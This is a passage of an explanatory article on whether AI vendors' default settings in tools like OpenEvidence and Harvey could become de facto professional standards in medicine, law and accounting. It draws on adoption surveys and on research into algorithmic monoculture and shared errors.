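# When AI vendors' defaults become professional standards in medicine, law and accounting

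## How professions set standards and where AI defaults enter

Doctors, lawyers and accountants sell judgment that their clients can rarely check. Each profession therefore has standards for competent work, which courts, licensing boards and reviewers use to decide whether a practitioner fell short. Over the past three years, many practitioners have started to consult large language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. Vendors include both the few companies that build the most capable models and the many more that sell professional products running on them. They decide what a tool does when the user gives no instruction, which tasks it declines, and which answer it puts first when several are defensible.

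No medical society, bar association or accounting board adopted the decisions built into vendors' default settings. Those decisions could still become the standard for good work if enough practitioners use the same tools and leave the settings unchanged. Some observers expect this and see it as a loss of professional control. Others would welcome it wherever the settings improve on what practitioners did before. Still others doubt that courts and professional bodies will let a vendor's product set the standard.

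### Who sets professional standards

Several institutions set standards for medical treatment in the United States. Specialty societies, such as the American College of Cardiology, publish clinical guidelines, which are recommendations on how to diagnose or treat a condition, usually with a grade for the strength of the evidence. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, and hospitals decide who may practise on their wards. When a patient sues, the court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, the level of skill and care that the law requires of a competent member of the profession. Judges and juries learn what that level is mainly from other doctors testifying as experts. A guideline can support the testimony on either side, but it seldom decides the case alone.

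Lawyers have more formal rules. A state's highest court typically adopts rules of professional conduct, modelled on a text from the American Bar Association, that cover competence, confidentiality, honesty towards the court and the supervision of staff. Judges also act directly against lawyers who mislead them. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a large firm, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for error-ridden filings. Yet the conduct rules leave most daily work open, including how many databases a lawyer should search and which clauses belong in a lease. A client who sues for malpractice usually has to show, again through experts, what a competent lawyer would have done.

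Of the three professions, accounting relies most on written standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes auditing standards for listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the auditing standards for most private companies and runs a peer review program in which accountants from one firm examine another firm's files. These standards still leave plenty of room for judgment. For example, an auditor must gather "sufficient appropriate" evidence, but the standards don't specify how many invoices to check. Many smaller firms fill the gap with quality control materials, such as manuals, checklists and audit programs, bought from commercial publishers, so vendors influenced accounting practice well before AI.

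A written standard is a text that an authorised body has adopted. A custom is what members of a profession ordinarily do, whether or not any rule requires it. A de facto standard is a practice that people treat as required although no authorised body has adopted it. For example, a checklist from a popular commercial manual would be a de facto standard if a peer reviewer marked a firm down for not completing it, even though the auditing standards require only that the firm do the work and document it.

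### Defaults, refusals and value judgments

A default is what a tool does or proposes unless the user changes it. TaxDome, which sells practice software to accounting firms, has an AI feature that names the documents clients upload. In the year to January 2026, it named more than 11.2 million documents, and users renamed 220,977 of them, or 1.97%. The company interprets this as trust in the tool, but it could also mean that most names were good enough or that users didn't check them. The count alone can't establish which explanation is right. Leaving a default unchanged has little consequence for a file name, but it would matter more if the tool were proposing a tax treatment.

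A refusal occurs when a model declines a task, or does only part of it, because of how its vendor trained or configured it. OpenEvidence, for example, is an AI search tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical journals and guidelines. According to Paragi (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, an assessment for teaching hospitals in Louisiana, the tool withholds any answer that it cannot link to a source, so a doctor may get no answer to a question that the literature does not cover. Paragi also describes a test on difficult specialist exam questions in which the tool never answered "I don't know", although its best overall accuracy was 34%. The vendor's rule apparently blocks answers that lack a source but does little about doubtful ones.

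A value judgment is a choice between defensible options that facts alone do not settle. A doctor might ask a model about treatment for a frail 84-year-old with advanced cancer. The answer could open with chemotherapy that may add some months of life, or with care that keeps the patient comfortable at home. Either order is defensible, and a hurried reader will give more attention to whatever comes first. Vendors also build more technical judgments into these products. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that rates medical literature under GRADE, an established framework that researchers developed for judging the quality of evidence. Anyone who applies GRADE has to decide how much a study's flaws matter, and here the vendor's software makes that decision.

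Vendors and customers can set all of these in four places:

- Training. The vendor shapes the model's answers with examples and feedback. Users cannot see this directly or undo it. The order of the cancer treatments would most likely come from here, often without anyone having chosen it.
- Published behaviour rules. Some model builders publish a document on how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and train towards it. General policies on refusals usually appear there.
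- The product's instructions. The company that sells the tool writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and it picks the sources and the checks on the output. TaxDome's naming scheme and OpenEvidence's rule on unsourced answers belong at this level. So does the choice of guidelines: Paragi lists licensing agreements with the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network and several specialty societies, and a society without an agreement may have less influence on the answers.
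- The customer's own configuration. Since April 2026 clinicians have been able to write reusable templates that change how OpenEvidence responds, and to share them with colleagues through a marketplace.

One product can combine defaults from more than one of these levels. Harvey, the best-known AI product for law firms, once had its own legal model. Sacra, a market research firm, reports that Harvey dropped it after general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic outperformed it on Harvey's own test, and that the company now focuses on ready-made sequences of legal tasks. A law firm that buys Harvey therefore takes on choices made by at least two companies before it changes any settings.

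### From default to requirement

A vendor's choice must pass through four steps before it can bind a professional who never agreed to it. Suppose, for example, that a CT scan ordered for another reason reveals a single solid 7-millimetre nodule in the lung of a low-risk patient. Most such nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers. Under the 2017 guideline of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, the doctor may repeat the scan at any point from six to twelve months later.

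1. A vendor sets a default. When a doctor asks for a follow-up plan, the tool writes "repeat CT in 6 months". This is within the guideline. It is also a value judgment, because an earlier scan finds a growing cancer sooner but is more likely to show too little change to settle the matter, which can mean further scans and more worry.
2. Professionals leave it in place. Six months is perfectly acceptable, and a doctor who prefers ten has to notice the number, think about it and type another. How often people bother is something trials of default settings can measure.
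3. It becomes custom. After a few years most patients with such nodules get a scan at six months. Younger doctors have hardly seen anything else.
4. A court or reviewer treats the custom as required. One doctor orders the scan at eleven months, the nodule turns out to be cancer, and the patient sues. An expert testifies, quite honestly, that competent doctors scan at six months.

If the jury accepts that testimony, the permitted range shrinks from "six to twelve months" to "six months", even though the Fleischner Society has not changed its guideline. The same could happen in auditing if an inspector accepts a default sample size as the standard.

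The chain can break at any step. Doctors may edit the plan. Courts can find even a universal custom negligent, and they may give more weight to the guideline than to common practice. Custom is the step that depends most on the market, because a default can become ordinary practice only if a large part of the profession encounters it, either through a shared tool or through different tools that happen to have the same default.

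### How many professionals use AI

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US doctors surveyed had brought at least one of 17 listed AI applications into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, though the earlier lists were slightly shorter. Another 9% were unsure which applications their practice offered. The most quoted figure, 81%, combines these two groups. The survey labels it "any awareness or use", but the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gave it as the share of doctors who use AI. The most common application was summaries of medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% two years before, while only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Doctors thus turn to AI most often for an account of what good practice is, which is where a vendor's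 default could pass for a professional norm.

Lawyers report similar levels of AI use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on more than 700 respondents. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly and 47% at least three times a week, up from 27% in 2025. A survey by the legal software company 8am (2026) found that 69% of legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. It was conducted in autumn 2025 with more than 1,300 respondents, according to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). The 8am survey also found that 43% of firms had no AI policy, so in many offices nobody above the individual lawyer is deciding which defaults to accept.

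Estimates of AI adoption in accounting range from 34% to 98%, depending on what is counted. CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* (2026) cites the software company Karbon's figure that 98% of accounting professionals use AI, and adds that 88% use it in client service while one firm in five has an AI strategy. Accounting Today's *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing* reports that 60% of 1,000 US accountants who do tax research had adopted AI tools in a March 2026 survey, up from 33% a year before. Thomson Reuters (2026) counts only tax firms that deploy generative AI across the organisation, and puts the figure at 34%, up from 21%. Companies that sell software to accountants are behind all three surveys, so the direction of change is more reliable than the levels.

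### How many use the same AI

None of these percentages shows reliance on a common source, because two lawyers who both use AI every day may be using products that disagree. Medicine has by far the best data on such reliance. A study in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 followed the use of OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026. As Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports, monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and 51.9% of their questions concerned clinical decisions. These users include nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports 952,008 clinicians over the whole period, of whom 556,200 were physicians. Many questions were outside the asker's specialty, where a clinician is least equipped to overrule the answer. The share of such questions ranged from 35%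 in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, the highest. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study counted questions and users, and did not test whether the answers were right or whether anyone followed them.

The company's own claims are higher. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* repeats a figure of 65% of US doctors for April 2026, and the NBC News story that Currier (2026) quotes equates this to roughly 650,000 active users. That is hard to reconcile with 556,200 physicians over two and a half years. A 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career service for doctors, found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share for ChatGPT, according to a New York Times story that ran in the Miami Herald as *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026). It seems fair to estimate that about half of US doctors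 use OpenEvidence. In a survey at one large academic hospital, cited by Paragi, 66.7% of the responding hospitalists (clinicians who treat inpatients) used AI and 51.9% used OpenEvidence, so more than three in four of the AI users used OpenEvidence.

Doctors mostly adopted OpenEvidence on their own, and their hospitals found out later. The app is free and carries advertisements, many of them from drug companies. According to the Miami Herald, executives at Mount Sinai in New York learned last year that a third of the system's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced a link to the app from its patient records. In December OpenEvidence offered hospitals nationwide free integration with their record systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The same launch includes tools for continuing education and for maintaining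 certification (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). If doctors take these up, one vendor will supply both the answers they use at the bedside and part of the training that is supposed to keep them able to judge those answers. OpenEvidence's competitors include a chatbot from the reference work UpToDate and a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has released for clinicians.

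Law firms have widely bought AI tools, but there is less evidence that they share one product. In 2025, all 40 large firms that gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology used AI tools made for legal work. Harvey claims half of the Am Law 100, the hundred US firms with the highest revenue, as customers in *Helping law firms and companies collaborate at scale*. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports that it had more than 3,000 customers by September 2026. A firm counts as a customer even if few of its lawyers use the program. Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Law that 80% of its attorneys had adopted legal-specific tools, but across the surveyed firms, a smaller share of lawyers used AI than used older software such as electronic billing. Many firms also sign for only one year at a time so that they can switch products.

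Accountants also share a general-purpose tool. In the tax research survey, 90% used public models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity or Claude, while 46% used AI made for tax work and no specialised product reached more than 25%. The 90% presumably describes people who already use AI, since only 60% reported adopting it. CFOtech reports that Karbon's survey found 87% of accounting professionals using ChatGPT. A tax adviser who asks ChatGPT about a deduction mostly gets defaults that its vendor set for the general public. It is less clear how far advisers rely on the answer, because 67% of those in the tax survey also used established research services such as Thomson Reuters Checkpoint, where they can look up the rule.

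## The case that shared models will set standards nobody chose

On the most worrying view of shared AI, a profession can lose control of its standards even if no tool malfunctions. This can happen if each practitioner just adopts a product that improves her own work and leaves most of the settings alone. The vendor's defaults can then become binding requirements, step by step, without anyone choosing that result.

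None of the works discussed below defends this whole chain for medicine, law and accounting together. Anyone making the case has to combine a mathematical model of hiring, studies of machine-learning errors, an argument from medical ethics and a theory about malpractice law. Researchers have observed two of the links. Many professionals use the same tool, at least in medicine, and commercial AI systems have failed on the same people more often than chance would predict. The other links are arguments: that sharing a tool can make professional work worse overall, that custom will become legal duty, and that later evidence will then seem to confirm whatever the tool proposed.

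### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same components. The usual worry about it comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a comparable shock.

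Their model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The candidates vary in quality, but the firms have only imperfect rankings to judge them by. Each firm can use a ranking from its own recruiters, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other firm's recruiters, or one from the only vendor in the market. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but it is the same for both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

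Suppose the true order of merit is Anna, Ben, Carla, but the vendor's list puts Carla ahead of Ben. If both firms use the list, one hires Anna, the other hires Carla, and Ben is left out. Had recruiters at the second firm used their own judgment, they might have made a different mistake, or none, and Ben would have had a chance. Independent judgment therefore has some value to whichever firm hires second, even if it is less accurate on average than the list.

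A firm whose rival relies on recruiters always does better with the algorithm, because it gains accuracy and the two firms' mistakes stay unrelated. If the rival already uses the algorithm, the firm gains accuracy by adopting it too but loses that independence. The loss outweighs the gain when the algorithm is barely better than the recruiters. Once the algorithm is sufficiently better, using it is the best choice whatever the rival does.

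Both firms can still lose by making that choice. Let V(A|A) be the expected quality of a firm's hire when it and its rival both use the algorithm. Let V(H|A) be the quality when the firm uses human recruiters against a rival with the algorithm, and V(H|H) the quality when both use recruiters. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gains nothing by switching either way:

V(A|A) = V(H|A)

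But a firm with recruiters does worse against a more accurate rival, which is more likely to take the best candidate first:

V(H|A) < V(H|H)

When a hiring algorithm is just accurate enough that each of two firms prefers it, both would still hire better people if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

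The harm arises only when the algorithm's advantage is large enough to make adoption rational but too small to make up for the lost independence. A much better algorithm leaves both firms better off. The losses can also be small. In one of the paper's examples, with three candidates, the total quality of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that they can construct cases where sharing an algorithm turns the firms' hires from a net gain into a net loss, but also that sharing has no effect under one common model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for the original model. The theorem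 proves that the harm is possible but gives little reason to expect it to be large.

### Two clinicians with one tool

The hiring result does not apply directly to the professions, because two doctors can both reach the right diagnosis but two firms cannot hire the same person. In both settings, though, it helps when different decision-makers' mistakes are unrelated, and this benefit is easier to see in medicine.

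In an invented example, two clinicians each miss 10% of the cases of some disease, and their misses are independent. A patient with the disease who sees both goes undiagnosed only if both miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Both clinicians then adopt a tool that misses 8% of cases, and they follow its answers. Each now misses fewer cases, but they miss the same ones, so a patient who sees both goes undiagnosed 8% of the time, eight times as often as before.

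Patients who see only one clinician are better off, since their risk of being missed falls from 10% to 8%. But with these numbers, total missed cases rise if more than two patients in nine see both clinicians, and fall if fewer do.

The two clinicians' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. But even if the second clinician missed half of the cases that the first one missed, a patient who saw both would go undiagnosed 5% of the time, which is still better than 8%. The advantage disappears only when the second clinician misses at least 80% of the cases that the first one missed.

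The example's assumption that the clinicians follow the tool every time matters more. If each of them independently caught half of its misses, a patient who saw both would go undiagnosed 2% of the time, and a patient who saw only one would go undiagnosed 4% of the time, much less often than before. The example also leaves out false alarms, which two independent readers produce more of, and assumes that whoever is right prevails when the clinicians disagree.

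The same reasoning applies to law and accounting, where other professionals also check the work. Opposing counsel tests a lawyer's research, but if both sides use a tool that ranks an important precedent far down the results, the judge may never hear of it. A peer reviewer from another firm examines an accounting firm's files, but may not question a sample that is too small if the reviewer's own software proposes the same size.

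Neither clinician has a reason to give up the tool, since her own miss rate fell. A hospital that reviews its clinicians one at a time would record two improvements. As in the hiring model, each choice is sensible on its own, and the loss appears only when someone looks at the choices together.

### The same people, failed everywhere

Sharing a tool also changes who bears the errors. Before the two clinicians adopted theirs, whether a patient's condition was missed depended partly on which of them she saw. Afterwards, the tool misses the same patients, perhaps those with unusual symptoms, whichever clinician they see.

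The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have developed this into the most prominent objection to monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) illustrates the objection with a job applicant. Someone rejected by one firm's algorithm may still be hired by a firm that uses a different one, but if all firms use the same algorithm, the applicant may find no work anywhere. Creel argues that people in this position could reasonably reject the whole system if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model) are unconvinced, partly because when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up unemployed however firms choose. That reply is weaker in medicine, because the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed.

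*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this phenomenon outcome homogenization, the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. The paper measures it by dividing the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate that unrelated failures would produce. A result of 1 means no more shared failure than chance. In the clinician example, the result rises from 1 to 12.5 after both clinicians adopt the tool, because their joint failure rate is then 8%, compared with the 0.64% that two unrelated error rates of 8% would produce.

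The team then tested whether shared components cause shared failures. They trained sets of models on credit and census data to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same records, while in others each model learned from its own records drawn from a common pool. The sets with shared records generally failed the same people more often, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

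Results for shared base models were less clear. Image classifiers built on one large pre-trained model failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' prediction. With text, the method that left the base model unchanged produced the most shared failure. Many products used in the professions run on a few general models, but two legal tools built on the same model will not necessarily make the same mistakes. Much may depend on how each vendor adapts the model.

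Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded together more often than they would by chance. When one vendor improved its system, the gains went mostly to people the other systems already served correctly.

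The same researchers looked at 656 images of skin conditions. Three AI models failed or succeeded together more often than expected on darker skin and slightly less often than expected on lighter skin. Two dermatologists showed no such difference. These systems are older and narrower than the language models that professionals now use, but the study shows that buying from different vendors does not guarantee independent errors.

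Shared models may set standards nobody chose partly because vendors train them on data with the same gaps. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a small group missing from the data that every model learns from. All the models may then fail that group, however accurate they are on everyone else, so trying several providers becomes closer to trying just one. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease. A random sample of 1,000 records will contain no such patient about 37% of the time, and reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Training more models on a sample with no such patient would not help, because they would have no example to learn from.

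### One model at the point of care

Even if the market offered models with different errors and different values, a patient whose clinic or app uses a single product would get advice from only one of them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, call this risk a deployment monoculture. They found no sign that the language models they tested were less diverse in their values than a panel of physicians, but each model gave nearly the same recommendation every time they asked, so asking the same model again adds little.

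Patients can get other views by choosing another doctor or asking for a second opinion, and members of a care team argue with one another. Chandak and colleagues point out that models advising patients directly have no comparable safeguard.

Patients have more protection when a model advises their doctor than when it advises them directly, because the doctor can disagree with it. But to the extent that doctors accept the model's answer, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same model's answer from another doctor. If about half of US doctors use OpenEvidence, two doctors picked at random will both be users roughly a quarter of the time. The share is probably higher within a hospital that has built the app into its patient records. It is lower if one counts only cases in which both doctors consult the app about the same patient and follow its advice.

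The argument is strongest for value judgments. Two oncologists might disagree about chemotherapy for the frail 84-year-old, so a patient who dislikes the first recommendation might hear a different one from the second doctor. That becomes less likely if both oncologists start from an AI answer that lists chemotherapy first. Error statistics will not record the loss, because later events will not show that the order of two defensible options was wrong, whereas a missed tumour is usually discovered eventually.

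Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in healthcare spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. A widely used model that leaned towards aggressive treatment could shift both care and spending. Chandak and colleagues did not measure whether models have this effect on what clinicians or patients do.

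### From shared habit to legal duty

*When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 paper by law professors Froomkin and Kerr and computer scientist Pineau, explains how a habit of using AI could become compulsory. Malpractice law adjusts the standard of care as technology improves. The paper argues that once a machine-learning system is demonstrably better than human doctors at some kind of diagnosis, the law will treat failure to use it as substandard care.

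Disagreeing with the system then also becomes legally risky, because a doctor who overrides a system with a better record than her own will struggle to defend herself in court if she turns out to be wrong. Hospitals and insurers also have a financial reason to rely on the system, since they can save money on specialists. Froomkin and colleagues call the end point a diagnostic monoculture, in which medicine and the courts standardise on a mechanised approach to diagnosis in a given field. Of the works in this section, theirs comes closest to describing the full chain, though only for medicine.

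Their argument depends on superior accuracy, so it gives a court no reason to prefer a lung scan at six months to one at ten. Both are within the guideline, and neither is more accurate. But the accurate diagnosis and the six-month default come in the same product. A doctor who has to use a tool because it finds more cancers will also see its follow-up intervals and its order of treatments, and may have to explain why she departed from them. This bundling is probably the most plausible way for a vendor's value judgment to gain legal weight.

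In *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) argues that the design of clinical AI already works as unofficial medical regulation. Aiersilan draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which means that software can constrain people much as legal rules do. Designers shape which diagnoses a doctor considers when they choose the training data, the goal that training optimises and the layout of the screen. The argument is conceptual and includes no data on doctors or courts, so it cannot establish that this is already happening.

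Aiersilan also describes doctors who face liability both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool. A cautious doctor might therefore do what most colleagues do, which would strengthen the custom.

Other lawyers dispute the malpractice prediction. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a duty to rely on AI arises only if an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors can understand enough about it to make an informed judgment. An app that doctors downloaded before their hospital knew about it would fail the endorsement test, but it might pass once the hospital had connected it to its patient records.

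### Why the change could go unnoticed

A medical society that revises a guideline publishes the new text, usually with its reasons, and members who disagree can say so. A vendor can change a default in an update without anyone voting on it, and users may notice only a slightly different answer. The tool in the lung nodule example might start proposing eight months instead of six. Both intervals comply with the guideline, so no rule would require anyone to ask why the number changed. Updates also make any outside check on a model out of date. Chandak and colleagues describe the value profiles they measured as observations of particular versions.

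Ordinary quality control could miss the harm as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the losses in their model can persist at a low level, without a dramatic failure that draws attention to them. In the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, accuracy figures did not show that some sets of models were failing the same people. Creel told Stanford HAI that vendors may not know when their systems all fail the same people. To find out, someone would have to follow individual patients or clients across several providers, which a hospital's usual review of its own staff does not do.

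After some years, a shared default could change the evidence that later standards rely on. Doctors and researchers learn which treatment is better by comparing patients who received different ones. Froomkin and colleagues describe a system that always recommends a particular drug for a type of cancer. If doctors follow it, no new data will show whether radiation would have worked better for some patients. Similarly, if nearly everyone with a small lung nodule has a scan at six months, a later guideline committee will have plenty of evidence about scans at six months and very little about scans at ten. It might then recommend six months for that reason alone. The next model would learn from the new guideline and from patient records that reflect the old default.

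There could also be fewer doctors who can judge cases independently. If AI takes over most diagnosis in a specialty, fewer young doctors will train in it, leaving fewer people who can notice the system's mistakes or label new data for its successor. The problem is harder with tumours, because a mistake may not come to light for years.

Froomkin and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their article. They claim only that nobody could be confident that a system trained on the results of its own decisions would stay good or keep improving, not that it must get worse. They were writing about diagnostic systems that learn from labelled cases and outcomes. Today's language models learn largely from text, so the feedback loop would have to run through journals, guidelines and clinical notes. Any clinical trial that deliberately compares alternatives would interrupt it.

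A similar loop is conceivable in law. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) applies the hiring model to legal institutions that all rely on one algorithm. Corbo argues that quality might decline too gradually to notice, while bad decisions accumulate as precedents, and unusual facts or new legal trends are overlooked. The argument is an analogy unsupported by measurements, but it is plausible because common-law judges mostly rule on the arguments that the parties bring. If the tools on both sides leave an argument out, no court decides whether it is sound, and future lawyers and models have no ruling to find.

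## The case that convergence on good defaults improves practice

Independent judgment is worth protecting only if it is reasonably good and its mistakes are independent. People who welcome shared defaults doubt that one or both of these conditions hold. They can point to decades of research showing that similar patients received very different care, and to a large trial in which radiologists found more cancers when they all used the same software.

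Hedden and Raghavan made the fullest theoretical defence in April 2026. Raghavan had helped to start the worry about monoculture by co-writing the 2021 hiring model, but the two now conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Nearly all their examples concern hiring, however, and they leave medicine to future work.

### Who goes without

They answer the worry about exclusion by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed and that someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even if every firm uses the same ranking. Once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next firm. Only people ranked too low for any of the available jobs are rejected everywhere.

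Critics also fear that a shared algorithm could shut out a whole group, such as an ethnic minority. Hedden and Raghavan find that either a shared algorithm or separate ones can be more likely to do this, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs at 90 firms. If the firms share an algorithm, a group of ten gets no jobs only if the algorithm ranks all of them in the bottom ten. Separate algorithms seem far less likely to all rank the group that low, but they can leave people without work who don't rank low anywhere. For example, someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite.

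A single algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find, because investigators can examine one ranking instead of 90 that interact. The same could hold for professional tools. If a medical society thought six months was too early for a second lung scan, it could raise this with one vendor, whereas changing the habits of thousands of doctors might take years.

Newer evidence complicates the reply about jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses data that follow the same applicants across several employers, which earlier studies lacked. To be sure their risk of being rejected everywhere is below 0.1%, applicants would have to send 25 applications, compared with 10 if the employers' decisions were independent. The same number of people may still find work, but some of them have to search for much longer, which a count of filled jobs doesn't measure.

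### Second chances and gaming

A rejected applicant can normally improve her CV and try elsewhere. If every firm relies on the same score, she may not get a fresh start. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications. They also point out that separate algorithms favour people who can send more applications, since each one is another chance of a lucky score.

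Second opinions in medicine mostly help patients who have the time and insurance to see another doctor. If every clinic gave the same good advice, a patient who could see only one doctor would be at less of a disadvantage.

The opposite worry is that a shared algorithm gives people too much control, because everyone knows which algorithm to game. A drug company might find it easier to influence prescriptions by targeting one popular app than thousands of doctors with different habits. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also game separate algorithms, one at a time. An algorithm that averages several scores would be harder to game, because a trick that works on one score barely changes the average. They conclude that these considerations give no compelling reason to prefer either shared or separate algorithms.

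### Many judgments or one

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. The most striking result on it comes from Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, who model a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each applicant has a true value, which firms can only estimate:

estimated value = true value + error

Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own, with independent errors. Every firm makes an offer to anyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that just fills the jobs.

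If each firm makes its own estimate, an applicant finds work when her highest estimate is above the cutoff. Suppose Alice is better than Bob, but any one firm has a 25% chance of rating Bob higher. With many firms, both applicants will get a lucky overestimate from at least one. These overestimates will be about the same size, so Alice's best score is almost certain to beat Bob's. As the number of firms grows, they hire almost only the best applicants, even though no single firm judges any better. If the firms share one algorithm, its errors remain however many firms there are.

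The result depends on very large errors being rare. If wild overestimates are common enough, firms can learn little about an applicant from her highest score, and in the limit firms that judge separately do no better than chance. Applicants may also prefer monoculture. The same number find work either way, but under monoculture each successful applicant gets offers from every firm and can take her first choice. Monoculture hurts the firms and the strong applicants whom the shared algorithm underrates.

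Hedden and Raghavan accept this result but qualify it in three ways. One is that people's errors are not independent either, just like those of algorithms, which often learn from overlapping data. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Doctors who trained at similar schools and read the same journals presumably share some blind spots as well, so a profession without AI is only partly a polyculture.

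Firms can also look for other information if they expect to gain from it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total quality of their hires is at least half the best achievable. This holds if every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and the guarantee weakens as sources become more biased. Hedden and Raghavan regard the possible harm as modest because the loss is usually much smaller than the limit. But a guarantee of half the best possible result would not reassure many hospitals. The incentive to look elsewhere may also be weaker in the professions. A firm that spots an overlooked candidate gets to hire her, but when a doctor spends an extra half hour checking another source, most of the benefit goes to the patient.

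### Pooling many models into one

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can combine many judgments. They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's quality had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same estimate of each candidate. In polyculture, each firm used its own. In pooled monoculture, all firms used the average of the firms' separate estimates.

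Averaged over 1,000 runs, the quality of hires was highest under pooled monoculture, slightly lower under polyculture, and somewhat lower still under ordinary monoculture. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once. Pooled monoculture did best because every decision used all the estimates, while under polyculture each firm used only its own.

But correlated errors, which weaken the case for polyculture, weaken pooling too. If n estimates each have an error of standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

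σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 25 independent estimates and σ = 0.5, pooling cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling cuts the error only to 0.36, and no number of estimates could bring it below 0.35. The simulation assumed independent errors, so its result is a best case for pooling.

A vendor could pool by asking several models each question and combining their answers. This would cost more than using one model, and it would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that pooling is always practical. Pooling the views of hiring managers, for example, would require asking every manager about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of using an algorithm.

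Pooling also suits questions of fact better than value judgments. The average of several estimates of a tumour's size is probably closer to the truth than any one of them. But if half the models would put chemotherapy first for the frail 84-year-old with cancer and half would put comfort first, there is no average to recommend. A pooled tool would be more useful here if it showed the doctor the split.

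### The treatment nobody tries

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is a general form of Froomkin and colleagues' worry about untested cancer treatments.

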